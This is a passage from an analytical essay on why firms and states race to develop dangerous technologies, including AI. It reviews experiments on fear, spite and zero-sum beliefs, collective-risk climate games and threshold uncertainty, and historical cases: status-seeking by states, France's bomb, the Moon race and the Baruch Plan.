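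The belief also varies between societies. Joanna Różycka-Tran, Paweł Boski and Bogdan Wojciszke (2015) measured it in 37 countries by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as that one person's success usually means another's failure. It tended to be stronger in poorer and more hierarchical societies. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva traced it to family experience in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023), a survey of about 20,000 Americans. People whose families had risen economically or had immigrated to the United States held the belief less strongly, while people with enslaved ancestors held it more strongly.

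These differences are evidence against the idea that zero-sum thinking is a fixed part of human nature, but they also show why it may be hard to change. Slavery did enrich some people at the expense of others, so someone whose family learned that lesson has a reason to believe it. A short explanation may be enough to correct a judgment about a purchase, but a belief based on generations of experience will probably change only with different experience.

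A zero-sum belief about a technology race can also be partly true. Only one developer can be first, and a military advantage for one state may be a disadvantage for another. The error is to extend this to everything at stake, because a strictly zero-sum view leaves no room for a catastrophe in which both sides lose. None of the three studies covered dangerous technology, so they do not show how often this error leads anyone to race.

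### Telling the motives apart

Fear has the strongest experimental support. When attacking brought no profit, people often attacked opponents who could attack them but rarely attacked those who could not. Evidence for spite is stronger in contests over a prize. Zero-sum beliefs are widespread but only indirectly connected to racing. The results of the AI-race experiment are consistent with fear, spite, zero-sum beliefs and greed.

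These experiments are fairly encouraging about the prospects for cooperation between rivals. If most people who race do so out of fear, verification and credible promises could remove much of the pressure to race. However, the experiments do not show that leaders of firms and states are like the participants. As Hobbes observed, a few people who want to dominate can also make everyone else's fear reasonable.

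A better experiment would include the possibility of shared ruin and let the experimenter prevent the rival from racing. It could use the payoffs from the worked example with two developers. Some participants would face a rival who can race, and others a rival who cannot. In a third condition, the rival cannot race and participants first work through examples that show how both can gain or lose together. For each motive, participants who have it strongly enough should behave as follows.

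| Condition | Afraid of the rival | Wants to be ahead | Holds a zero-sum belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival free to race | Races | Races | Races |
| Rival cannot race | Holds back | Races | Races |
| Rival cannot race, and examples show the payoffs | Holds back | Races | Holds back |

Racing against a rival who cannot race earns less money on average than holding back, so greed could not explain it. If few people raced in the second condition, fear would be the main problem. If many raced there but few in the third, the cause would be a mistaken belief. Those who still raced in the third would be giving up money for a lead, and their share of the participants would be an estimate of the share of people with a *w* above 2/7. To test whether these people want status in the strict sense, the researchers could announce the winners' names in half of the sessions and see whether more people race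 in those sessions. Jing, Gries and colleagues, in *War or peace?*, have already used the button game to study how people's view of the interdependence between great powers affects defensive attacks, so a version with participants from rival countries would also be feasible.

Language models would be poor substitutes for human participants in experiments on whether people race out of fear or ambition. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran Fernández Domingos and Han's race with seven models and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate the payoffs. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe moves also reacted differently to rivals and to being ahead or behind.

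## What do groups do when failure ruins everyone?

In the collective-risk dilemma, unlike in the AI-race experiment, one player's failure to do their share can ruin everyone. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game to simulate dangerous climate change.

Six players each began with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment. An equal share of the target was €20, half of each player's starting money.

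| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player's money if all pay half | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

If the risk is *p*, a player who cares only about money should be willing to pay up to 40*p* euros to remove it, which is €36 at a 90 per cent risk and €4 at 10 per cent. Paying €20 is therefore worthwhile at 90 per cent, makes no difference on average at 50 per cent, and loses money on average at 10 per cent. Groups succeeded most often at 90 per cent and least often at 10 per cent.

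But half of the groups failed even at 90 per cent, when success would have left them five times as well off as giving up. They failed narrowly, with an average of about €113 in the account, so another €1.20 from each player would have saved them.

Distrust alone does not explain this well. Suppose a player expects the other five either to pay their full shares or to leave the group short whatever she does. Paying €20 leaves her with €20 if they pay and an expected €2 if they don't, while paying nothing leaves her with an expected €4 in either case. She should pay if she thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the others will. On these assumptions, the players are in an assurance game where cooperating takes little trust.

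The assumptions leave out the possibility that the others will cover her share. If she pays nothing, the other five can each pay €24 and keep €16, which is much better than ruin. Everyone therefore has a reason to hold out and hope that somebody else will pay the difference. Like Schelling's two drivers at a crossing, the players all want to avoid the same outcome but disagree about who should give way.

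The success rate of 50 per cent comes from only ten groups, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version, and every group in that study succeeded, according to Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) in *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*. They suspect that players tried harder because the money went to a particular reforestation project.

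### Inequality and communication

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues ran the game with 240 students in Magdeburg at a 50 per cent risk (*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, 2011). A computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In some groups it took €2 a round from every player. In others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they meant to pay.

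In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Wang, Jusup and colleagues tested an even more limited form of communication on 351 students in Kunming, also at a 50 per cent risk. Between two of the rounds, the players answered up to five yes/no questions about their feelings and expectations, and saw one another's answers. The table's first two rows give the Magdeburg results and the last three give the Kunming results.

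| Group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| Six players, equal money | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Six players, unequal money | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Three players | just over 50% | over 90% |
| Seven players | over 30% | 60% |
| Eleven players | about 10% | about 20% |

Communication helped in every row, as expected in an assurance game, where a player who believes the others' promises has a reason to keep her own. Players in Magdeburg mostly kept theirs. Groups with unequal money pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80. In Kunming, groups that couldn't communicate often gave up once they fell behind, while groups that could communicate kept paying and, if they failed, usually missed only narrowly. However, each Kunming figure comes from only 8 to 11 groups, and even the rise from 2 to 6 successes in Magdeburg could plausibly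 be due to chance (*p* = 0.085 in a one-sided test).

Smaller groups also did much better. This is encouraging for technologies that only a few firms or states can develop, but less so for technologies that many people could develop.

In the unequal groups, success depended on whether the rich paid more and did so early. In the first round when players could choose freely, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had paid about the same in total, including the computer's payments, while in failing groups the rich had paid €12.83 each and the poor €18.17. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more during the free rounds.

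The rivalry formula shows why rank could make such a bargain harder. If an unequal group pays exactly €120, a rich and a poor player end with €40 between them. If nobody pays in the free rounds, their expected amounts are €20 and €14. When neither minds the other's gain, both accept any division from 20–20 to 26–14. When each subtracts half of the other's amount from their own (*w* = 0.5), both accept only divisions from 22–18 to 24–16. The rich player now rejects equality because she would lose her lead, and the poor player insists on a smaller gap. The range disappears only at *w* = 1, so moderate rivalry still leaves room for a deal but makes one harder to reach.

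### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in all these experiments knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe would do left cooperation intact, but uncertainty about the threshold at which it would happen made cooperation collapse.

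A smaller game with invented numbers shows why. Six players each decide whether to pay €5, and each loses €20 if too few pay. Suppose everyone knows that all six must pay to prevent the loss. Each player then saves €20 by paying €5 if the other five pay, but wastes the €5 if they don't. This is an assurance game, and it remains one if the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €30, because a player whose payment prevents the loss still saves €20 on average.

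The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the number of payments needed is equally likely to be anything from one to six. Each payment then reduces the chance of catastrophe by one sixth, which is worth €3.33 to the person who makes it but costs her €5, so she does better not to pay, whatever the others do. But if nobody pays, each loses €20, whereas each would lose only €5 if everyone paid.

When a group knows the threshold for catastrophe, fear of crossing it deters cheating, because a single missing contribution can trigger the catastrophe. When the threshold is uncertain, a missing contribution only makes catastrophe somewhat more likely, and most of that extra risk falls on other people. Governments can agree on a clear limit well short of the danger, but a state can slightly exceed that limit without causing a catastrophe, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties to deter cheating.

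Threshold uncertainty is a serious problem for AI, since nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before its developers lost control of it. But if a catastrophe in the small game cost each player more than €30, a one-sixth reduction in the risk would be worth more than the €5 payment, and everyone would do best to pay despite the uncertainty. Mokos and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an uncertain threshold can even increase contributions if success is valuable enough. With sixty players and payments that each reduced the risk by one sixtieth, the loss would have to exceed €300. Threshold uncertainty is therefore most damaging when there are many players and the loss is moderate, and a few developers who all expect ruin could still have good reason to hold back.

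### Does rivalry make groups fail?

A player who wants to be ahead has an extra motive to pay less than the others, because whoever pays least ends up richest if the group succeeds. She may also prefer failure if it leaves her ahead. Suppose that in the game of Milinski and colleagues, five players pay €20 each, the sixth pays nothing and nobody covers the gap, so the group fails. At a 90 per cent risk, the sixth player can expect €4 on average and the others €2 each. If she also paid €20, everyone would have €20 left. Under the rivalry formula, she prefers failure only if 4 − 2*w* is greater than 20 − 20*w*, which requires a *w* above 0.89.

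The threshold is 2 − 1/*p* for any risk *p* of at least one half. It falls to 0.33 at a 60 per cent risk and to zero at 50 per cent, where even the slightest wish to be ahead exceeds it. Ordinary rivalry should therefore matter when failure has about an even chance of causing ruin, and much less when ruin is almost certain.

In the experiment that Mokos and colleagues ran in Hungary, failure was expensive but not ruinous. They put 288 people into 48 groups of six and gave each player 3,000 units, worth about €8. Each group had to collect 9,000 units. In the ordinary version, players in a group that missed the target lost half of their remaining money for certain. In the competitive version, the two players with the most money left after a failure kept 90 per cent of it, the middle two kept 50 per cent and the bottom two kept 10 per cent. Players who had contributed less than the others therefore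 lost less when the group failed, as a rich country might if it could buy protection from a disaster it had done little to prevent.

In the competitive version, a player who gives nothing keeps 3,000 if the group succeeds and 2,700 if it fails, so paying is better only if a single payment of 150 would complete the target. Apart from that case, Mokos and colleagues are right to call giving nothing a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

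The target was reached by 18 of 24 groups (75 per cent) without competition and 12 of 24 (50 per cent) with it. A difference this large would arise by chance fairly often even if competition had no effect (*p* = 0.135 in a two-sided test). A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the success rate runs from about zero to 50 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 25 points, the researchers would have needed about 58 groups in each condition instead of 24. Their conclusion that the experiment confirms the harm done by competition is therefore too strong, though the result is also no evidence that competition is harmless. The paper was a working paper and had not been peer reviewed.

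Even when the rules rewarded giving nothing, only 6 of the 144 players in the competitive groups gave nothing, the same number as in the ordinary groups. Average contributions fell from about 8,370 units per group in the ordinary groups to 7,440 in the competitive ones, which was still more than four fifths of what they needed.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the desire for rank, because participants competed for money. Their scores on a competitiveness questionnaire before the game did not predict how much they paid. In a Hungarian survey reported in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), people with a strong need to compete did contribute less to a common pot. But the survey's 265 respondents made hypothetical choices and had no catastrophe to prevent.

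The competitive version tests the effect of a consolation prize for being the least damaged. A state might expect such a prize after a limited nuclear war, or after an epidemic for which it alone had a vaccine. A catastrophe that kills everyone has no such prize, so the Hungarian result, even if it is real, probably overstates the effect of competition in that case.

### Repeated damage and players who let others pay

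Some people hope that smaller disasters would frighten rivals into cooperating before the final one. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, tested a version of this idea with 540 students in Nottingham. The game was nearly the same as the original, with £40 per player, a target of £120 and a 90 per cent risk. Thirty groups played without further losses. In another thirty, every player lost £1 each time the group was behind schedule at the end of round 2, 4, 6 or 8. In the last thirty, these losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16.

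The payments that would prevent the smaller losses also counted towards the target, so preventing those losses cost nothing extra. Yet only 9 of the 30 groups with constant losses and 12 of the 30 with rising losses avoided all of them. Contributions rose when a loss was near and fell afterwards. About the same share of groups reached the target in all three conditions.

Milinski and Innocenti explain this by the mix of players in each group. They call anyone who paid at least £20 a "fair player" and anyone who paid less an "extortioner", because the others had to make up the shortfall or face ruin. By that definition, 190 of the 540 students (35 per cent) were extortioners. Fair players paid more when their group contained more extortioners. They could usually cover for two or three, but rarely for four or five. In one group with four extortioners, one fair player paid all £40 she had and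 the other paid £28, which saved the group from ruin and let the others keep what they had left.

Financially, most fair players were right to give in. Suppose one player has paid nothing, the other five have paid £20 each, and they can reach the target by paying another £4 each in the last round. A fair player who pays keeps £16. If she refuses and the group fails, she has an expected £2. The free rider ends with £40 if the others pay and an expected £4 if they don't. Rivalry can lead a fair player to refuse. If she subtracts *w* times the free rider's payoff from her own, she will refuse when 2 − 4*w* is greater than 16 − 40*w*, which means *w* is above 0.39. She can be much less competitive than someone who would ruin five honest partners, and her resentment is easier to sympathise with. Rivalry may therefore do more harm by making people refuse to rescue a free rider than by making them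 prefer that everyone is ruined.

The evidence that extortioners are a fixed type of person is weaker. Milinski and Innocenti classified players after the game by their total payments, so a group with many extortioners was necessarily more likely to miss its target. A player's first payment predicted their total only moderately well (the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.61), and the first payment is itself part of the total. Nobody in the experiment tried to discipline these players, although the Max Planck Society's press statement *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) presents them as a type whom nobody can discipline. The smaller losses fell equally on everyone in the group, so an extortioner who paid more bore the whole cost and got only a sixth of the benefit.

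The result also doesn't show that warnings are useless. The students knew the odds of ruin from the start, so they learned nothing new about the danger from losing £1. A real accident could change people's minds about how likely a catastrophe is. In the original experiment, half the groups succeeded when the risk was 90 per cent, but none did when it was 10 per cent.

### From forty euros to extinction

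People who risk losing €40 may not behave like people who risk their lives. The original results and the high-stakes ultimatum games both suggest that greater danger makes cooperation easier. But in the collective-risk games an experimenter announced the odds and everyone believed them, whereas developers of a dangerous technology disagree about the odds. A developer who puts the risk at 10 per cent has as little reason to hold back as the players in the bottom row of the first table, even if she is persuaded that others will cooperate.

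One of the main criticisms in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026), a review of 165 sources, is that in most games people are asked to give money, whereas much of what matters in practice is refraining from something harmful. Of the studies reviewed, 107 involved only giving and 31 only taking. The games resemble a technology race even less. A player who pays €20 is poorer, but she does not risk being subjugated by those who paid less, which was Pettit's worry about disarmament. The games therefore leave out most of the fear that drove people to attack in the button experiments.

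One generous player can make up for another's missing payment, but if a single reckless laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, the other laboratories' caution cannot make up for it. If each of six developers independently had the same 65 per cent chance of doing their share as the Nottingham students, all six would do so only about 7 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because many of the students held back expecting others to cover for them. Where nobody can cover, a player gains nothing by holding out, and the game is closer to a pure assurance game, which is safer for rivals who trust one another but more dangerous if even one of them is determined to race.

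Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends everything. The experiments are more realistic here than they look, since groups could not replay the game after losing. But they had ten rounds in which to watch one another's payments and adjust their own to reach a known target. Developers may have no comparable measure of how close they are to disaster, and they can hide what they are doing. A near miss is the closest thing to a chance to correct course, and it helps only if people survive it and agree on what it meant.

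The players were mostly students. Of the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed, 92 used only students, while 21 included groups such as policymakers or people working in affected industries. The review also cites two studies that compared people's behaviour in a game with their donations to a real climate cause, and found that cooperation in the game may be a poor predictor of donations. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions help a group succeed than about how often real governments or firms would.

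## Do states take risks for prestige?

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that firms and states seek rank as individual people do. Experiments with students cannot establish this, because a wish shared by every member of a government may still have little effect on its policy.

Institutions may filter out personal motives. A president who wants a national triumph needs money from a legislature and cooperation from officials, who may question its purpose. But institutions can also strengthen a motive, as when admirals ask for a battleship because another navy has one. Some evidence suggests that a leader's own values affect policy. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth 2014) describes a comparison of American presidents from the South, where a "culture of honor" was strong, with presidents from elsewhere. A model predicted that leaders who cared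 more about not being seen to back down would use force more often in military disputes, have longer and deadlier disputes, and win more of them. The record was consistent with these predictions. There have been few Southern presidents, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions remove personal motives altogether.

Leaders may also respond to rank differently from the people in most experiments. Renshon (2017), in the *Introduction* to *Fighting for Status*, outlines two experiments, one of which compared senior political and military leaders on a Harvard programme with other people of similar backgrounds. The leaders played a game about war and peace for real money. Across the two experiments, fear of losing status made people more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment. The effect was strongest in people who prefer hierarchy, and power weakened it.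 High office may therefore make people less worried about losing status, unless those who prefer hierarchy are also more likely to reach it.

Finally, a state may want rank only because rank is useful. Dafoe and colleagues say conflict is often a "contest of expectations", in which each side tries to convince the other it will stand firm. If everyone expects lower-ranked states to give way to higher-ranked ones, a state at the top can get what it wants without fighting. Its government could spend heavily on prestige while caring only about safety and wealth, just as Powell's states worried about relative gains only because a rival might use them in war. *Why Status Matters in World Politics* notes that traditional theories give status no independent role in conflict between major powers. If those theories are right, a government that could get safety another way would lose interest in rank.

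### Rank or a reputation for standing firm

Leaders often speak of honour and prestige when they mean something other than rank, such as a reputation for resolve. Dafoe and colleagues define a reputation as a belief about how someone tends to behave, based on their past actions. A reputation for resolve is the belief that a state is unlikely to back down in a certain kind of dispute.

Two rivals can both have a reputation for resolve, even though only one can outrank the other. A government that fears looking weak might therefore accept a freeze on a dangerous technology if its rival visibly stopped at the same moment.

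The outbreak of the First World War shows how hard it is to distinguish the two motives. On 24 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told his fellow ministers that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon thinks the Russian leaders saw the crisis as mostly about status. The material stakes were very low, and Russia would almost certainly have improved its odds by delaying the war a year or two.

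Jack Levy disagrees in Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, a discussion of Renshon's book. He and William Mulligan had concluded that Russian leaders in the same crisis were worried about their reputation for resolve, their influence in the Balkans and the balance of power. Levy points out that when Sazonov reported to the tsar the next day, he said little about status and a good deal about preventing Austrian dominance in the Balkans.

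Counts of wars by motive depend on many judgments like this one. Richard Ned Lebow classified wars since 1648 by motive and attributed 58 per cent mainly to standing and only 18 per cent to security. Renshon, who thinks status matters a great deal, cites those figures as an example of hyperbole.

### States that get less standing than they expect

If every state always wants more status, that desire cannot explain why only some start conflicts. Renshon therefore looks at status deficits, which are gaps between the standing a state has and the standing it thinks it deserves.

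He measures standing using the network of diplomats that states send one another, giving more weight to recognition from high-ranking states. He uses a state's material capabilities, such as military power, to estimate the standing it expects. He compares each state mainly with its peers, because a small Pacific island isn't really competing with Britain. For example, a state that ranks third among ten peers in capabilities but seventh in diplomatic standing has a status deficit.

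Renshon found that states with status deficits were more likely to start conflicts at every level of intensity, from crises to wars. The relationship had not weakened since the nineteenth century, and it held even in groups of states that rarely used force. Dissatisfied states also tended to pick opponents that were weaker than themselves but higher in status. Conflict does seem to raise a state's status. *Status Deficits and War* (2016), an earlier article by Renshon, reports that states that started or won conflicts gained substantial status over the next five and ten years. Joslyn Barnhart observes in the roundtable that starting a conflict raised a state's status almost as much as starting and winning one.

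Renshon describes dissatisfied states as "overwhelmingly more likely" than satisfied ones to start military disputes. The phrase doesn't quantify the difference, and even a large relative difference can mean a small absolute risk, because wars are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a satisfied state starts a war in one year out of 200 and a dissatisfied state in one year out of 50. The dissatisfied state would be four times as likely to start a war in a given year, but it would still start none in 98 per cent of years.

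It is also uncertain whether status deficits cause conflicts. Renshon lists eight earlier lines of research on a similar idea, of which four found the expected relationship, two had mixed results, one found no relationship and one found the opposite. His own data are more complete, but he acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Causation could also run the other way, since governments may send fewer diplomats to a state they expect to cause trouble. Robert Trager notes in the roundtable that a dissatisfied state is by definition strong for its status. It may attack weaker states of relatively high status simply because most states look weak and high-ranking by comparison with it.

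Renshon uses historical cases to check the direction of causation. Between 1897 and 1911, German leaders who thought Britain and France denied them their due standing built a large navy, acquired mostly worthless colonies and provoked crises over Morocco. In his account, they wanted status before they adopted this policy. One question is therefore whether better treatment would have satisfied Germany. Michelle Murray, in a book reviewed in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, argues that refusing to recognise rising powers' claims is the main cause of spiralling competition when power shifts. But if the German leaders wanted recognition for the influence it would give them, ceremony alone would not have satisfied them.

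### Why France built the bomb

Nuclear weapons endanger everyone, and Renshon found that acquiring them was one way states could raise their standing. This supports the second premise, that a dangerous technology offers rank to those who develop it.

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives three explanations for why states acquire nuclear weapons. The first is security, since a state whose rival has the bomb may want one to deter an attack. The second is domestic politics. Scientists, officers and politicians may promote a bomb because it brings them budgets, careers or votes, and may exaggerate a foreign threat to get it built. The third is norms, or shared ideas about how a modern and important state behaves. A government may build a bomb as a symbol of national greatness, or give one up if the symbol loses its appeal. Sagan uses norms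 to explain both why France built a bomb and why Ukraine gave up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union.

When France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, President Charles de Gaulle declared the country stronger and prouder. The usual security explanation is that France feared the Soviet Union and had stopped trusting American protection, especially after the United States forced it to abandon the Suez expedition in 1956. Sagan objected that French leaders had begun to move towards a bomb in 1954, before Suez. He also asked why other European countries that had the necessary skills and faced the same Soviet threat did not build one.

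Neither objection is decisive. French leaders already had a reason to doubt American protection in 1954, because the United States had declined to rescue their besieged garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. West Germany, the most obvious comparison, promised that year not to make nuclear weapons, but Britain faced the same threat and built them.

France also built much more than it needed for a symbol. A successful test was enough to make it a nuclear power, but it went on to build bombers and then submarines that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. This is what one would expect if security mattered a great deal, although submarines can bring prestige too, so the arsenal does not rule out Sagan's explanation. French leaders may have been keener to start the programme because of prestige, and may then have decided what to build out of fear of attack.

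France was the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, so any status it gained did not come from being first. Renshon notes that status can mean belonging to a group, such as the great powers, as well as a place in a ranking. A state that has lost the race to develop a technology may therefore still want to join the group that has it. That is a problem for restraint if each new member adds to the danger, though a latecomer has less reason to hurry than a state that needs to be first.

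### The race to the Moon

The Moon race is a clearer case of status-seeking. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Eight days later, President John F. Kennedy sent a memo asking his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". He mentioned a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon and a landing. Kennedy had not yet chosen a goal and was looking for a contest that would suit the United States.

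The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it would need a far more powerful rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would matter less. Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the Moon programme mattered for international political reasons and that he was "not that interested in space". Apollo cost about $25 billion, and NASA's share of federal spending exceeded 4 per cent at its height.

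The recording is unusually good evidence because Kennedy was speaking privately and rejected a more respectable motive. It does not show that he valued rank for its own sake. American officials thought newly independent countries would judge the two political systems partly by their achievements, so prestige could bring influence. Contractors and politicians also had their own reasons to support the programme. But the United States could have bought science or missiles more directly, and its choice of this goal is hard to explain unless it wanted to be seen to win.

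The United States and the Soviet Union both took risks to get ahead in the Moon race. In 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in a new Soviet spacecraft that had failed its unmanned tests. Haste probably contributed to these deaths. But the risk was to a few volunteers, and a failed Moon flight could not destroy either country. In the worked example with two developers, the further loss *C* that each side suffers in a catastrophe would have been close to zero. The Moon race shows that states will spend a lot of money and risk some lives for prestige, but not that they will accept a serious chance of their own destruction.

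Kennedy also tried to end the competition. In September 1963, he asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition and suggested a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. He had raised the idea privately in 1961 with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who turned it down and said disarmament had to come first.

Yin (2017) argues that diplomacy is ineffective when actors fight for status, and the offer of a joint moon landing seems at first a good example. A joint landing would have been a tie, which is worth little to a side that expects to win. Congress accordingly barred NASA from spending its budget on a joint landing without congressional consent.

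On the Soviet side, fear may have been the larger obstacle. The rockets that launched cosmonauts were closely related to the missiles that carried nuclear warheads. Khrushchev's son Sergei said decades later that his father refused to cooperate in 1961 because doing so would have shown the Americans how few missiles the Soviet Union had. According to Sergei, his father was coming round to the idea by the autumn of 1963, but the Soviet government had not formally accepted. Nobody can test whether Khrushchev would have agreed, because Kennedy was killed that November and Johnson pursued the plan with less interest. The plan therefore failed for several reasons, and only some of them involved prestige.

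American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975, six years after the first Moon landing. Cooperation was easier once the contest was over, as one would expect if status had been the obstacle. But relations between the two governments had also improved by then, which would have reduced their fear of each other and could also explain the cooperation.

### What would show that a state wants prestige?

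A government's reasons for racing are easier to infer from what it builds, whether it shows it off and what it does after losing than from the race alone. Public statements are less informative because leaders have reasons to disguise their motives.

Prestige abroad is a poor explanation for weapons that a government conceals even after building them, because status requires an audience. In Renshon's theory, an event changes a state's status only if it is public, dramatic and unambiguous. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and revealed them in 1993, after taking them apart. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Secrecy before a programme succeeds is weaker evidence against a prestige motive. The Soviet Union concealed its Moon programme, but would certainly have publicised a landing.

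Another test is whether a state prefers impressive equipment to useful equipment. Renshon is persuaded that strategic need cannot explain why countries buy aircraft carriers. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman made a similar argument about other weapons, expecting states that belonged to more international organisations to buy more high-status ones, such as supersonic aircraft. These states did, but they also bought more armoured personnel carriers and propeller aircraft, which carry little prestige. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like good evidence that states buy weapons for prestige.

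This test can also fail when the parties disagree about what is useful. In 2018, Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered torpedo that could destroy an American port and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could avoid missile defences. Barry O'Neill argues in Levy and colleagues' roundtable that the weapons' appeal was probably prestige. Neither Russia nor the United States can defend itself against the other's existing missiles, he reasons, so the new weapons do not change the strategic situation. But a Russian planner who expects American defences to improve could see the new weapons as insurance. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know what Russian leaders privately believed about those defences.

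A state's behaviour after losing a race helps show whether it was seeking security or prestige, because that behaviour is harder to disguise. A state that fears a rival's atomic bomb still has a strong reason to build its own, and the Soviet Union hurried to do so after Hiroshima, testing its first bomb in 1949. Being second to land on the Moon brings much less glory than being first. The Soviet Union continued its Moon programme for a few years after the Americans landed but abandoned it in the 1970s without sending anyone. The United States also lost interest, cancelling its last planned landings and flying its final Apollo mission to the Moon in 1972. On this evidence, fear was a stronger motive in the early nuclear race than in the Moon race, although technical failures and cost also influenced the Soviet decision to stop.

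Germany's naval race with Britain is a test of what happens when prestige competes with safety. In 1911 and 1912, Germany gave up the race and moved money back to the army, which it needed against France and Russia. Levy regards this as a case of a great power that was unwilling to fight for status. But Germany was also losing the race, so even a government that cared about little except rank might have stopped. Germany did not need a treaty or a change of heart to stop, and its relations with Britain improved for a time.

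## When have rivals held back together, and what made it possible?

Germany could give up its naval race with Britain on its own because, as a land power, it could accept second place at sea. When second place might be fatal, a government will usually stop only if its rival stops too. Between 1946 and 1987, governments tried to agree on limits for atomic bombs, nuclear tests, biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They failed to agree on the bombs and partly succeeded with the tests. They banned biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on a huge scale. They almost eliminated the ozone-destroying chemicals.

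### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that his country would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once a system of international control was working. His speech, given in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous enough to threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so finding one would prove that someone was cheating. Punishment would be swift, and none of the five great powers could veto it.

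Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. At the end of December, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

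Each plan required the other side to go first. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then dropped out with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time, saying that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

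Some invented numbers illustrate how much trust this required. Suppose Moscow valued a finished system of control at 6, carrying on as before at 2, and opening its territory but then having the Americans walk away at −3. It should then have opened up only if it thought the Americans had more than a 5/9 chance, or about 56 per cent, of following through. If the inspectors' findings would also have helped American bombers, lowering the worst outcome to −10, the chance had to be above 75 per cent.

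Moscow had grounds for that fear. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to strike. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) describes how the transparency that makes an agreement trustworthy can also make a state less safe.

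There is also evidence of ambition. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway thinks he also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. In November 1946, Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but Holloway warns against taking this as a sign that he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. If so, Stalin had reason to distrust an American offer as well as to want a bomb.

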